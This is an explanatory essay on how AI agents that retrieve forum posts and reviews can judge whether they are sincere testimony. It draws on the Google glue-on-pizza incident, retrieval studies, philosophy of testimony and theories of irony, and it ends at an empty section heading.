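# When an AI agent should treat retrieved human posts as sincere testimony

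## What happens when an agent reads a post as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as web search and act on what it reads. Philosophers speak of *testimony* when one person asserts something and another takes the assertion as a reason to believe it. Some of what an agent retrieves is text that people wrote for other people, such as forum comments, product reviews and social media posts. Many of these posts are honest reports by people who know their subject, but others are jokes, satire, fiction, hoaxes or advertising. An agent therefore needs a way to judge when it may treat a retrieved post as testimony, and how much to believe it.

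The best-known failure occurred in May 2024, when Google had just opened AI Overviews to all users in the United States. These machine-written summaries appear above Google's ordinary search results. Someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Landymore reported in *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* that the Overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then advised adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

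The glue recipe came from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums. Eleven years earlier, a user had posted it in nearly the same words in a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". According to the Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, the user also wrote that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and that they liked Elmer's school glue, though any non-toxic brand would do. The comment had eight upvotes, and the top comment in the thread gave the sensible answer, "Too much sauce, bro." Google's blog post *AI Overviews* attributed such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", and Google has since limited the use of humor and user posts in its summaries.

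Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, warns researchers against building arguments on cases like this one. Once a silly answer has gone viral, the people who type the query want to see that answer, and hardly anyone is at risk of believing it. The warning applies well to another Overview from the same weeks, which recommended eating at least one small rock a day. According to Google, practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before. The warning applies less well to the glue answer, because cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary problem and the Reddit thread was started by someone who had it.

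### From a question to an answer

Systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents for a question, including posts, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them.

The system first turns the user's question into its own search phrases. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, then reran the questions through the engines' APIs to see the searches behind them. The engines wrote new phrases for every answer, and the pages they retrieved rarely matched the results of an ordinary Google or Bing search. Every page ChatGPT cited came from its own search.

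Next comes ranking, which works mostly by closeness in meaning. A common method converts the search phrase and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *p*, and compares their directions:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The value approaches 1 when two texts concern the same thing, whether or not the writer meant what they wrote. A deadpan joke about sliding cheese can score as high against a question about sliding cheese as an earnest reply does, because it copies the form of an earnest reply. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that each standard deviation increase in how closely a page's best paragraph matched users' questions was associated with 15.5% more citations. Whether the page named its author made no reliable difference.

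The system then selects passages. The most detailed evidence on this step concerns Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each, downloaded the full threads behind its answers, and compared the comments it used with those it passed over. Votes mattered most. The typical chosen comment was at the 91st percentile of its thread by score, and the typical rejected one was at the 45th. Style also mattered. A comment one standard deviation more formal than its neighbors had 49% higher odds of selection, while an equal increase in the language of personal experience cut the odds by about a fifth. A system that selects this way would have some trouble with the pizza thread, because "Too much sauce, bro" is sincere and correct but does not sound like an answer, while the glue recipe does because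 it gives a measured quantity and a safety note.

When the model finally writes its answer, it mostly drops the posters' first-person wording. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but 0.06% in its own answers. A model can also use the first person itself. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found wording such as "my pick" in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Retrieval may also make a model sound more certain. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave one OpenAI model the same 11,000 queries with and without web search, and tentative words such as "maybe" were 40% rarer in the answers that used search.

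### What drops out on the way

A person who opens a thread sees much more than the comment, starting with the forum's name, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A cure for hiccups means something different on a medical forum than on a forum for bad advice. Reddit Answers typically blends material from about seven communities, each with its own habits, into one response.

Replies often contain objections or the writer's admission that they were joking. Goyal and colleagues found that comments answering the original post directly made up 92% of those selected but only 53% of all comments. Comments that moderators had marked as official were almost never selected. Many of these may be boilerplate, but they would also include any warnings from moderators.

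Votes remain available as a ranking signal, but they are easy to misread because the count doesn't distinguish "this worked for me" from "this made me laugh". The date matters because advice goes stale and because an old joke may refer to something that everyone knew that week. An author's history might show whether they usually give serious advice or post pranks. Some writers explicitly mark a post as sarcastic, most often by ending it with "/s", but a program that splits a page into passages can easily separate that tag from the text it applies to.

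The user could recover all this by following the link, but few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a source inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

### How often posts serve as sources

The share of posts among the sources of AI answers varies widely by system and subject. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. Of the references in these Overviews, 14.2% led to platforms without strong editorial control, mainly YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Reddit accounted for 0.87% and platforms outside those four for another 0.51%, so discussion forums in the narrow sense supplied less than 1.4%. The same group of platforms accounted for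 49.9% of the ordinary links on the first page of results, so by this measure posts make up a much smaller share of AI Overview references than of ordinary search results.

However, about half of those searches were about sports, and looking up a score doesn't require anyone's personal experience. For shopping, cars and beauty, the share rose to between 26% and 29%, though the samples were small. In Chen and Koudas's data from summer 2026, Reddit alone made up 13% of Gemini's citations on home internet service in the United States. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models 1,000 questions based on real Reddit posts, with web search available, and only 18 of the 4,932 citations were to Reddit.

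Commercial agreements give AI companies continued access to human posts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for real-time access to its content, and OpenAI followed with a deal worth an estimated $70 million a year.

### Four questions about a post

Before an agent relies on a post, it has four things to settle:

1. Is the post an assertion? That is, does the author present its content as true and stand behind it?
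2. Is the author sincere? A sincere author believes what they assert.
3. Is the author competent, meaning in a position to know?
4. Is the content true?

The answers can occur in almost any combination. A home cook who insists that searing meat seals in the juices is sincere but wrong. A mechanic who recommends a repair that the car does not need is competent but insincere. A paid reviewer who never opened the box may praise a kettle that happens to be excellent. The glue comment's author was not asserting anything about pizza, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were sincere or well informed.

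Skipping to the last question works best when the agent already knows enough to test the post. A modern language model has ample information that glue is not food, and the absurdity of advice to eat it is good evidence that the writer was joking. Skipping ahead works much less well for the questions that send an agent to a forum, such as whether a particular landlord returns deposits or which setting stops a particular printer from jamming. The agent has little independent knowledge to test those posts against, and a joking answer may sound plausible.

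Sarkar discusses a "garbage in, garbage out" defense of the glue answer, which holds that the system found an efficient route from a query to a text on the web and that the fault lies with the text. Sarkar replies that this only moves the error somewhere else. It is also wrong to call the comment garbage, because where it was posted it was a passable joke among people who could see that it was one. It became bad advice only when software took it out of that setting and presented it as a recipe.

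### Posts that are not sincere assertions

The table sorts the posts that fail on assertion or sincerity. The glue and rock examples are real; the others are invented or generic.

| Kind of post | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal irony | The author does not endorse the words and expects readers to see it | "Great update, my battery now lasts a full forty minutes." |
| Joke | The author wants a laugh, not belief | The glue recipe |
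| Satire | The author imitates a serious form in order to mock something | A news article that recommends a daily rock |
| Fiction | The author tells a story, often in the first person | "My landlord told me never to open the boiler room." |
| Repost without endorsement | The words belong to someone else | "My uncle sent me this: vinegar cures diabetes." |
| Hoax | The author stages a falsehood for the public to fall for | A doctored photograph of a shark on a flooded motorway |
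| Lie | The author asserts what they disbelieve | "Bone dry all winter," from the owner of a damp flat |
| Paid promotion | Money, and perhaps not belief, explains the praise | "Honestly the best mattress I've owned," from an undisclosed sponsor's account |

The rows differ in whether the writer means to deceive people. Irony, jokes, satire and fiction usually don't deceive their intended audience, because the writer and readers share enough background for the readers to understand what is going on (theorists disagree about how they do it). An agent goes wrong because it lacks that background, so restoring the context may be enough. Hoaxes and lies are meant to deceive people as well as agents, so even the full thread may look sincere, and the agent has to consider the writer's motives. Some of these falsehoods now target machines. The Daily Dot reports that soon after the Google deal, Reddit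 users discussed feeding fake posts to AI systems. Paid promotion is less clear-cut, since a sponsored reviewer may believe every word, but the payment makes the praise weaker evidence of belief.

Reposts can remove the signs that the original wasn't sincere. The rock advice began as an article in The Onion, a newspaper known for satire. A company that makes geological software had republished it on its own website, where it looked to a search system like one of the few pages on the subject. Quotation can cause the same problem. After the press had covered the glue answer, the advice appeared again in an AI Overview, this time with a news article about the mistake as its source. Fortune (2024) compared the loop to "Googlebombing", the old prank of manipulating links so that a chosen page tops the results for a phrase.

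Machine-written posts that pass as human need separate treatment because no experience lies behind them. "After six months with this blender, my mornings have changed" may come from a program that has never used a blender, and then the only person whose sincerity is in question is whoever published it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked 19,154 pages that four AI search engines had cited on politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classified about 16% as machine-written. The true share is probably higher, because the program had missed nearly a third of the articles in a trial on sites known for such text. However, the figure covers web pages of every sort, many of which don't claim to have a human author, so it is weak evidence of how common fake personal testimony is.

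### Why acting raises the stakes

Someone who searches and gets a page of links judges the sources themselves, and can see at least the name of each site. A written answer replaces much of that judgment, but someone still reads it before anything happens, and most people who read the glue advice will not follow it. An agent that acts on what it retrieves can remove this last check. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a computer, and its search returns an old forum prank that tells newcomers to delete a folder the operating system needs. A human novice might hesitate, or scroll down to replies that show it is a joke. The agent can delete the folder within seconds, and correcting the agent afterwards does not restore it.

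Actions are also harder to hedge than answers. An agent can express doubt in an answer ("one commenter suggests, perhaps as a joke"), but it must either delete a folder or leave it alone. Human readers of a thread have different backgrounds, so some of them will catch the joke. Copies of one agent repeat the same mistakes because they share blind spots, and they may well be reading the same page. Goyal and colleagues found that, for questions drawn from large communities, 42% of repeated searches returned an identical set of sources.

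An agent can check a post much faster than a human reader can. It can quickly open the whole thread, read the replies, look up the author's other posts and search for a second source. How much of this is worth doing depends on how the agent will use the post. It needs to check a command that deletes files before running it, but it hardly needs to check a tip about which film to watch tonight.

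## When a hearer is entitled to believe what someone says

Suppose a user asks whether a landlord returns deposits, and an agent finds a single comment on a local forum: "Got all of mine back in nine days." The agent knows nothing about the writer and has no way to check the claim. People are often in this position with strangers, and philosophers disagree about when they are entitled to believe what they are told. *Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. *Non-reductionists* hold that a hearer may trust the speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt. The dispute goes back to the eighteenth century, when David Hume defended a reductionist view and Thomas Reid a non-reductionist one.

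Both sides agree that a defeater removes the justification for believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes doubts the hearer actually has from those the hearer ought to have, given the evidence. The second kind is the bigger worry with software. An agent that reads one passage from a thread may have no doubts, but if it has also fetched a dozen replies in which people laugh at that passage, it ought to have some.

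### Reasons to trust a speaker

According to reductionism, learning from other people reduces to more basic ways of learning. A hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such reports have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. The main argument for the view is that hearers would be entitled to be gullible if they needed no positive reasons to believe what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. Under that standard, a reader who happened to have no grounds for doubt could justifiably believe whatever the blogger wrote. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, states the point as a rule of inference. If a significant share of things of some kind lack a property, nobody should conclude that one of them has it merely because it belongs to the kind. People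 often assert falsehoods, so a hearer should not conclude that something is true merely because someone asserted it.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised the best-known objection. To establish that people generally tell the truth, a hearer might check Alice's report by asking Bill, but then needs a reason to trust Bill. The chain of checks either circles back to Alice or never ends. Nobody has the time or equipment to confirm first-hand everything they have heard about history, medicine and biology, so if justified trust depended on such a check, almost nobody would be justified in trusting what others say.

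Fricker accepts that the general check is hopeless but argues that nobody needs it. Children simply believe what adults say, and no one can later justify all of those beliefs from scratch. A hearer needs only a reason to trust this speaker about this statement. Her position, *local reductionism*, defines trustworthiness for one utterance at a time. The utterance must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. A person who gets most things wrong can still meet this standard when reporting what they had for breakfast.

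Fricker requires every hearer to *monitor* the speaker, which means that the hearer would notice any signs of dishonesty or ignorance and react to them, mostly without conscious thought. A monitoring hearer may presume sincerity until something suggests otherwise. The hearer may presume competence in the same way, but only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own name, their workplace or what they did this morning. The tenant's statement about the nine days probably falls within that range. If the same tenant adds that the law gives landlords thirty days, the agent can no longer presume competence and needs some evidence that this person knows housing law.

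On Fricker's account, a hearer may presume that a speaker who seems sincere is sincere only because nearly all such speakers in fact are. The presumption would not hold in a community where that was false, and it does not hold on a forum for bad advice. An agent therefore needs to know something about where a post came from to decide how far to trust it.

Fricker also expects insincerity to show in a speaker's manner, but a written comment has no tone of voice. Her view that the hearer should work out why the person said something suits text better. When a reliable friend reports seeing a flying saucer, the hearer wonders whether she has gone crazy, been tricked, made a joke or really seen one. Fricker ranks this kind of explanation above a track record. That seems right for posts, since someone who has written accurate comments for years can still make a joke.

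Critics say that local reductionism is still too demanding. A traveler in a new country who asks a passer-by for directions seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by or local habits. Reductionists such as Tim Kenyon reply that the setting gives the traveler reasons to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers take psychology experiments to show that people are poor at noticing false statements. If so, monitoring speakers gives people little reason to trust them. Others dispute that reading of the experiments. An agent can compare a post with the writer's other posts and with the replies, instead of looking for signs in a face as people do, but this may or may not work better.

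### Trust as the starting point

The most discussed form of non-reductionism is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle. As described in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016), it allows a hearer to accept what a speaker presents as true if the hearer understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. "Presenting as true" covers reporting, describing, insisting and similar acts, with assertion as the standard case.

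The best argument for default trust compares testimony with perception. Nobody has to prove that their eyes are reliable before believing that there is a cup on the table, and philosophers who have demanded such a proof have struggled to supply one. Graham (2005), in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, points out that the standard objections to reductionism, which requires this kind of proof, are similar for perception and testimony: ordinary people lack the evidence for the proof, and requiring it over-intellectualizes what they do. A three-year-old, for example, learns a great deal from her parents but cannot assess their reliability.

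The main objection is again that default trust makes hearers gullible. Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. She reads that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt this, but no reason to believe it either, because she doesn't know whether aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use these words as we do. Believing the notebook seems irrational, yet default trust appears to permit it.

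Most agents know more than the finder of the notebook. A language model has learned a lot about forums, tenants and landlords, which can give the agent reason to believe or doubt a comment before it looks anything up. The objection is stronger when an agent retrieves a bare passage from a site it knows nothing about. Burge's account is also hard to apply to machines. It bases the hearer's entitlement on an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. Graham explains that these are the conditions that help account for how the ability arose, such as the setting in which a child learned to talk. A person who is unknowingly among habitual liars therefore keeps the entitlement. A language model learned from text that mixes jokes and fiction with honest reports, so it is unclear what its normal conditions would be, or whether accepting what people say would be reliable in them.

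The two camps differ less in practice than in theory. Graham defends a weak version of default trust, in which understanding what someone presents as true gives some justification for believing it, but possibly not enough. Other non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, want the hearer to stay alert for defeaters. Fricker would say that a hearer with a duty to stay alert no longer has a right to trust blindly, and is already assessing the speaker, with sincerity as the starting assumption. Both camps would then have an agent treat the tenant's comment in much the same way, starting from belief while watching for reasons to doubt it.

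Lackey's own view is a hybrid. The hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make relying on the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable. An agent reading the deposit comment could meet the hearer's requirement by noting that the topic is an everyday one and that people on the forum generally answer in earnest. If the writer was the landlord posing as a tenant, the agent would still lack justification, through no fault of its own. Some critics say that hybrid views inherit the old problems or create new ones. But having separate requirements for hearer and speaker is useful for judging agents, because it distinguishes carelessness from bad luck.

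### Deciding that a post is an assertion

All these theories assume that someone has asserted something and ask whether the hearer should believe it. Fricker explicitly takes for granted that the hearer knows the speaker has made an assertion with a certain content, and Burge's principle applies to what a speaker presents as true. So neither theory entitles an agent to believe a joke. Suppose someone asks how to stop a printer from jamming, and a comment reads, "Tell it the paper is cardstock. Never jams again." If the writer was making fun of the printer, they asserted nothing, so default trust doesn't apply. Even the most trusting non-reductionist seems to need to know whether a post is an assertion before asking whether to trust it.

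Burge replies that understanding also works by default. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, sets out a second principle alongside acceptance. It entitles a hearer who seems to understand someone as asserting something to take that understanding as genuine, without first proving that they are good at understanding people. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, traces the idea to a link that Burge sees between declarative sentences and assertion. Someone who hears "zebras are larger than red poppies" can often recognize an assertion from knowledge of the language alone. The entitlement holds even when the hearer is mistaken, so a reader who takes the cardstock comment at face value, with no sign that it is a joke, could on this view be justified in believing it.

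The reply succeeds against anyone who demands proof that each sentence is an assertion, since that demand would make it impossible to hold a conversation or read a forum. It helps much less with the posts that cause trouble. By Burge's own distinction, as Graham describes it, a hearer cannot recognize irony, humor or metaphor from the language alone and must work them out from context. Retrieval tends to remove that context.

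Malmgren notes that, on Burge's view, a hearer who misidentifies an utterance can still be justified in the resulting belief, but knowledge requires correctly identifying both the utterance's content and its force (whether it is an assertion or a question, for example). An agent's justified mistake doesn't help a user who wants to fix a printer. Malmgren also argues, against Burge, that people believe what they hear partly because they believe someone told them so, and that this second belief rests on experience. If she is right, doubt about whether a post is an assertion also weakens the justification for believing what it says.

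An agent can therefore start by reading a plain declarative post as an assertion. But it often has evidence that this default is unsafe, such as the forum's name or the fact that it has only a fragment of the page. The agent ought to have the doubt that such evidence raises, so choosing not to look is no excuse for lacking it.

### When nobody was speaking to the agent

Richard Moran and others think both camps overlook what happens between speaker and hearer. On their *assurance view*, a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and thereby invites the hearer to rely on them. The invitation itself helps to justify the hearer's belief. Defenders contrast an assurance, which can only be given deliberately, with ordinary evidence such as a fingerprint, which shows that someone was present whether or not they meant to leave it. Being told something also gives the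 hearer rights. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, lists a right to blame the speaker if the belief proves false and a right to pass challenges back to them, as in "Don't ask me, ask Ken."

It is doubtful that an agent receives any of this. The tenant was answering another tenant, and the agent read the post later. Lackey's argument against the assurance view concerns this kind of listener. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn, hidden nearby, overhears, only you have an assurance. But if she is as good a judge as you are and knows as much about your friend, her belief seems just as well supported as yours. Lackey concludes that the assurance adds nothing to the justification. Some defenders of the view, including Moran, also require that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have no defeaters, but Lackey replies that those conditions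 may then provide all the justification.

An agent that retrieves a public post seems more like an eavesdropper than someone the post addresses. Boyd allows that a book's author might assure any reader who picks it up, and a comment on an open forum looks similar. But a tenant who writes in a thread for tenants has certain readers in mind and leaves things unsaid because those readers know them. Sullivan and Alfano, in *A normative framework for sharing information online*, describe much of Twitter's audience as over-hearers of messages that spread word for word while their meaning shifts.

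If Lackey's objection is right, an eavesdropping agent can learn from the tenant's comment even though no one has promised it anything. But Evelyn does as well as you do only because the example gives her the same background knowledge. An agent usually lacks this shared background, and that matters more here than the missing promise.

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey also widens the notion of testimony. She holds that words can be testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes them to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. A historian, for example, can learn from a diary that its author meant nobody to read. On her view, it doesn't matter that the tenant never had an agent in mind. A reader who knows what glue is can't reasonably take the glue comment as cooking advice. The cardstock joke is harder, because a careful reader might take it as advice, and it would then count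 as testimony for that reader even though its author asserted nothing. A post that counts as testimony under Lackey's definition is therefore not necessarily sincere.

### What people commit themselves to online

The standard examples in this literature involve a speaker whom the hearer can see and who will be embarrassed if caught lying. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, explains honesty partly by the consequences of being caught. People remember who misled them and warn others through gossip, so a false report can damage the speaker's standing even with people who never heard it. A confident claim puts more of the speaker's reputation at risk than a hedged one. The obvious question about a stranger's comment is what the writer stood to lose. Someone who has used the same screen name on a forum for ten years has a reputation there, even if nobody knows their real name,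 while someone posting from a throwaway account has none.

In *Anonymous Assertions* (2013), Goldberg draws the related conclusion that speakers and hearers rightly expect less of each other when nobody can hold the speaker responsible. By that reasoning, an anonymous "nine days" deserves less trust than the same words from a named neighbor. But Sullivan and Alfano point out that whistleblowers and others who fear retaliation may share true information only if they can hide their identity. A tenant whose landlord still holds the deposit has good reason to complain anonymously, and less reason to hide if they have only praise, though most people on forums use screen names out of habit. An agent should therefore consider what the writer might fear or gain, and should not treat a missing name as proof of bad faith.

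Reposts are a separate problem because the person who spreads the words did not write them. Regina Rini (2017) calls sharing on social media "bent" testimony. People treat a shared story much as they would treat someone's word, but if it turns out to be false, the sharer can deny having asserted anything. According to Boyd, Marsili has argued that retweets are not assertions. In his 2025 chapter, Marsili stresses that they are deniable and cites Donald Trump, who said "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me" after passing on invented crime statistics.

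Record and Miller, in *People, Posts, and Platforms*, think that Rini goes too far in treating all posts and shares as testimony. Some posts congratulate, promise or make requests. In their view, someone who shares a post is mainly telling others that it is worth their attention, and may mean "I believe this", "I don't believe this!" or "What do you think?" They cite experiments in which people shared stories they recognized as fake because the stories would be interesting if true, and other research in which people held back from sharing for fear of harming their reputations. So if the deposit comment is a repost, an agent has a witness only if it can find the tenant who wrote it. Forty reposts are not forty witnesses, and may not even come from forty people, because the "amplification farms" that Sullivan and Alfano describe republish the same content under different names.

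Record and Miller find that the norms for original posts are unsettled too. They suggest that what a person may properly assert depends on the audience's need for information, and a single post can reach audiences with different needs. Misunderstanding can harm the writer. A British woman with about 170 followers tweeted a joke about AIDS before a flight to Cape Town. She meant to mock her own white privilege, but by the time she landed, many strangers had condemned her as racist. Writers can also exploit the confusion. An Israeli journalist tweeted that a Jerusalem hotel had refused him entry. After the hotel replied that its cameras showed he had never tried to go in, he called the tweet a joke. An author's later explanation is therefore evidence of what a post meant, but not conclusive evidence.

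For the tenant's comment, this makes the forum's habits especially important. Record and Miller observe that each Reddit community has its own norms. An agent can read the posted rules and a sample of other threads before it decides how seriously people there speak. It also has to compare the needs of different hearers, because a rough recollection may be good enough for people chatting about landlords, while someone about to pay two months' rent may need more than the tenant ever undertook to provide.

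Boyd argues that online readers often accept a claim because many users have endorsed it, while knowing almost nothing about its author. In his view, those endorsements help determine whether the reader is justified, so the people who gave them share the blame if the claim is false. He compares a forum to a communal library, where members are entitled to expect each other to keep the books in good condition. The author still bears most of the responsibility, and is not excused for lying because other users endorsed the claim.

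If Boyd is right, a stranger's comment can deserve more trust than its author alone would, provided that other members read it and would have objected to a falsehood. Often this condition isn't met, since nobody else may have read the thread, or members may have upvoted the comment because it was funny. An agent can't tell from the passage alone whether the condition is met. It needs to know whether other tenants of the same landlord replied, and whether people on that forum normally correct each other.

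### What distrust costs

An agent that believed no posts would avoid most of these difficulties, and would never recommend glue, but it could not say whether the landlord returns deposits. His tenants know, and a forum may be the only place where they have written about it. Ignoring posts also affects the people who write them. According to Sullivan and Alfano, one benefit of open platforms is that members of groups with little access to publishing can add to what everyone knows.

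In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker, a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker, uses the term *testimonial injustice* for the wrong done to a speaker when prejudice leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. Her central example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. The jury wrongs him by convicting him, and also by failing to treat him as someone who can know things and tell others.

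Ignoring a joke doesn't wrong anyone in this way, and neither does checking a claim on which a lot depends. Elizabeth Fricker notes that people want to see a speaker's credentials when an error would have serious consequences. A blanket refusal to believe posts is not prejudice in Miranda Fricker's sense either, since it applies to everyone who posts, although it does the most harm to people who have nowhere else to report what they know.

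Unequal treatment is the more serious risk. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers favored formal comments and tended to pass over the language of personal experience. Even without prejudice, this preference could disadvantage people who write in a second language or whose only authority is their own experience. An agent that accepts "The deposit was refunded in full within nine days" but skips "got it all back in 9 days no hassle" is selecting for style, which doesn't show which tenant is more honest.

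## How irony, jokes and fiction work in writing

Suppose a user asks about a suitcase, and an agent finds this review: "Superb suitcase. The wheel lasted all the way to the airport." An agent that takes the words literally will count the review as praise, and one that ignores the review because it is sarcastic will miss a customer's report that a wheel broke. The review is verbal irony, and its writer expects readers to recognize that the praise isn't meant literally. There are three main accounts of how an audience works out what an ironic speaker or writer means.

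### Three accounts of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following certain rules, or *maxims*, one of which is "Do not say what you believe to be false". A liar hides the fact that he is breaking this rule, while an ironic speaker *flouts* it, breaking it so openly that the audience looks for another meaning. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has leaked his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the leak. They can tell that he doesn't believe it, and they know that he knows they can tell. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something closely related, and the most obvious candidate is the opposite.

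The same reasoning works for the start of the review. A suitcase that loses a wheel so soon is not superb, so the writer must mean that it is bad. But Grice's audience already knew about the betrayal, whereas shoppers learn about the wheel only from the second sentence. An agent that retrieved only "Superb suitcase" could not make the inference.

Grice's account has trouble with that second sentence because the writer doesn't mean its opposite, that the wheel failed before the airport. Popa-Wyatt (2014), in *Pretence and Echo*, discusses a similar remark about a hotel room that costs $1,000, with half a bottle of champagne included. Guests do get the champagne, and the speaker is mocking the idea that this makes the room good value. Questions are even harder for Grice's account to explain, because they have no opposite for the listener to infer. For example, "Do you think we should stop for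 petrol?" can mock a driver who always keeps the tank full.

Grice himself noticed that saying something obviously false is not enough for irony. In his example, two people see a car with a shattered window, and one baffles the other by saying, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." Grice concluded that irony must also express a critical judgment or a feeling such as contempt.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson put this attitude at the center of their account, in which an ironic speaker *echoes* a thought that someone else has had, or might have, in order to mock it. The writer of the suitcase review could be echoing the manufacturer's advertising, an earlier five-star review or their own hopes when they bought the suitcase. They repeat "superb" to show how silly the word looks now. This also explains what was missing in the case of the car. Suppose a woman complains that people dump wrecked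 cars on her street, and a friend assures her that they don't. If she then points at the shattered window and says the car has all its windows intact, she is mocking the friend's assurance, and the remark works as irony.

*Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) used a reading task to test the theory that irony is an echo and so needs something to echo. People were more likely to see irony in an out-of-place remark if an earlier line in the story had given the speaker something to mock. In a forum thread, that earlier line is often in someone else's comment, which a search system may not retrieve.

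The echo account struggles when nobody seems to have had the thought that the irony is supposed to echo. For example, a fisherman watches a rusty old boat come into harbor and says, "Ah, the pride of the fleet!", though nobody had ever said or believed this about the boat. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) maintain that irony is always an echo, even where critics find its source vague. Defenders of the theory allow the source to be a general hope or norm, such as the expectation that people keep their boats in good shape. Popa-Wyatt finds this too general to explain a remark about one particular boat. The theory also risks becoming trivial if the source can be an imaginary speaker, because every sentence would then count as an echo.

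Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argue in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to an uninformed audience, and expects the real audience to see through the act. This easily explains the boat example, in which the fisherman plays someone who admires the boat. The reviewer plays an easily pleased customer who counts reaching the airport as a success and is addressing shoppers naive enough to agree.

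One case seems to go against this account. Bill has predicted that John is too stupid to solve a problem, and John answers, "Remember, I am stupid and I don't understand the matter." Here "I" refers to John, but it would refer to Bill if John were playing him. The philosopher François Recanati replies that John takes on Bill's opinion without taking on his voice. That seems right, but pretending to hold someone's opinion in order to mock it is very close to echoing it. Popa-Wyatt therefore combines the two accounts. In her view, a speaker pretends to hold one opinion, often an exaggerated one, and thereby echoes another that someone holds or could hold.

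An agent can use all three accounts of irony, because each gives it something different to look for. With Grice's account, it can look for a known fact that contradicts the words. With the echo account, it can look for an earlier statement that the writer might be mocking, and with the pretense account, it can look for a recognizable type of person whom the writer might be imitating.

### Recovering the writer's opinion

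A sarcastic reviewer usually has a sincere opinion. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, point out that an ironic speaker can be competent and honest while deliberately stating a falsehood. The suitcase's owner saw the wheel break, so the review may be good evidence once an agent works out what it means. The agent should reverse the review's stated judgment and conclude that the suitcase is poor, but still accept that the wheel failed at about the time its owner reached the airport.

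Sometimes the irony affects only one word. Popa-Wyatt quotes a customer who reached the bank at closing time and reports that the clerk "helpfully shut the door in my face". The clerk did shut the door, and only "helpfully" means its opposite. An agent that labels whole posts as sarcastic or sincere would either take "helpfully" literally or discard the true report that the clerk shut the door.

Reversing an ironic statement often recovers what the writer meant, but not always. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, used thousands of ironic tweets that people had rewritten to state the intended meaning. Most rewrites swapped in an opposite word or added "not", but some needed more than that. Someone who announced earnings of $174 for the month and mentioned a yacht meant that they hadn't earned much, so the figure stays the same.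 Another tweet, whose writer was "glad" that someone had passed on some news, was rewritten as a wish to have heard it sooner.

Other posts, such as the joke recipe for pizza with glue, contain no opinion to recover. Reversing the recipe only yields the advice not to put glue on pizza, which is true but doesn't help a user whose cheese slides off. An agent should therefore reinterpret a post when the writer seems to be expressing an attitude toward what the user asked about, and otherwise set it aside.

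When an agent reads a sarcastic review as a complaint, it should give that complaint somewhat less weight than a plain one, because it may have misread the writer. It should also tell the user that it read the review as sarcasm. For example, it could write "One buyer complained, sarcastically, that a wheel broke by the airport," so that the user can check the reading. Quoting "Superb suitcase" without comment would mislead the user.

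### Between irony and lies

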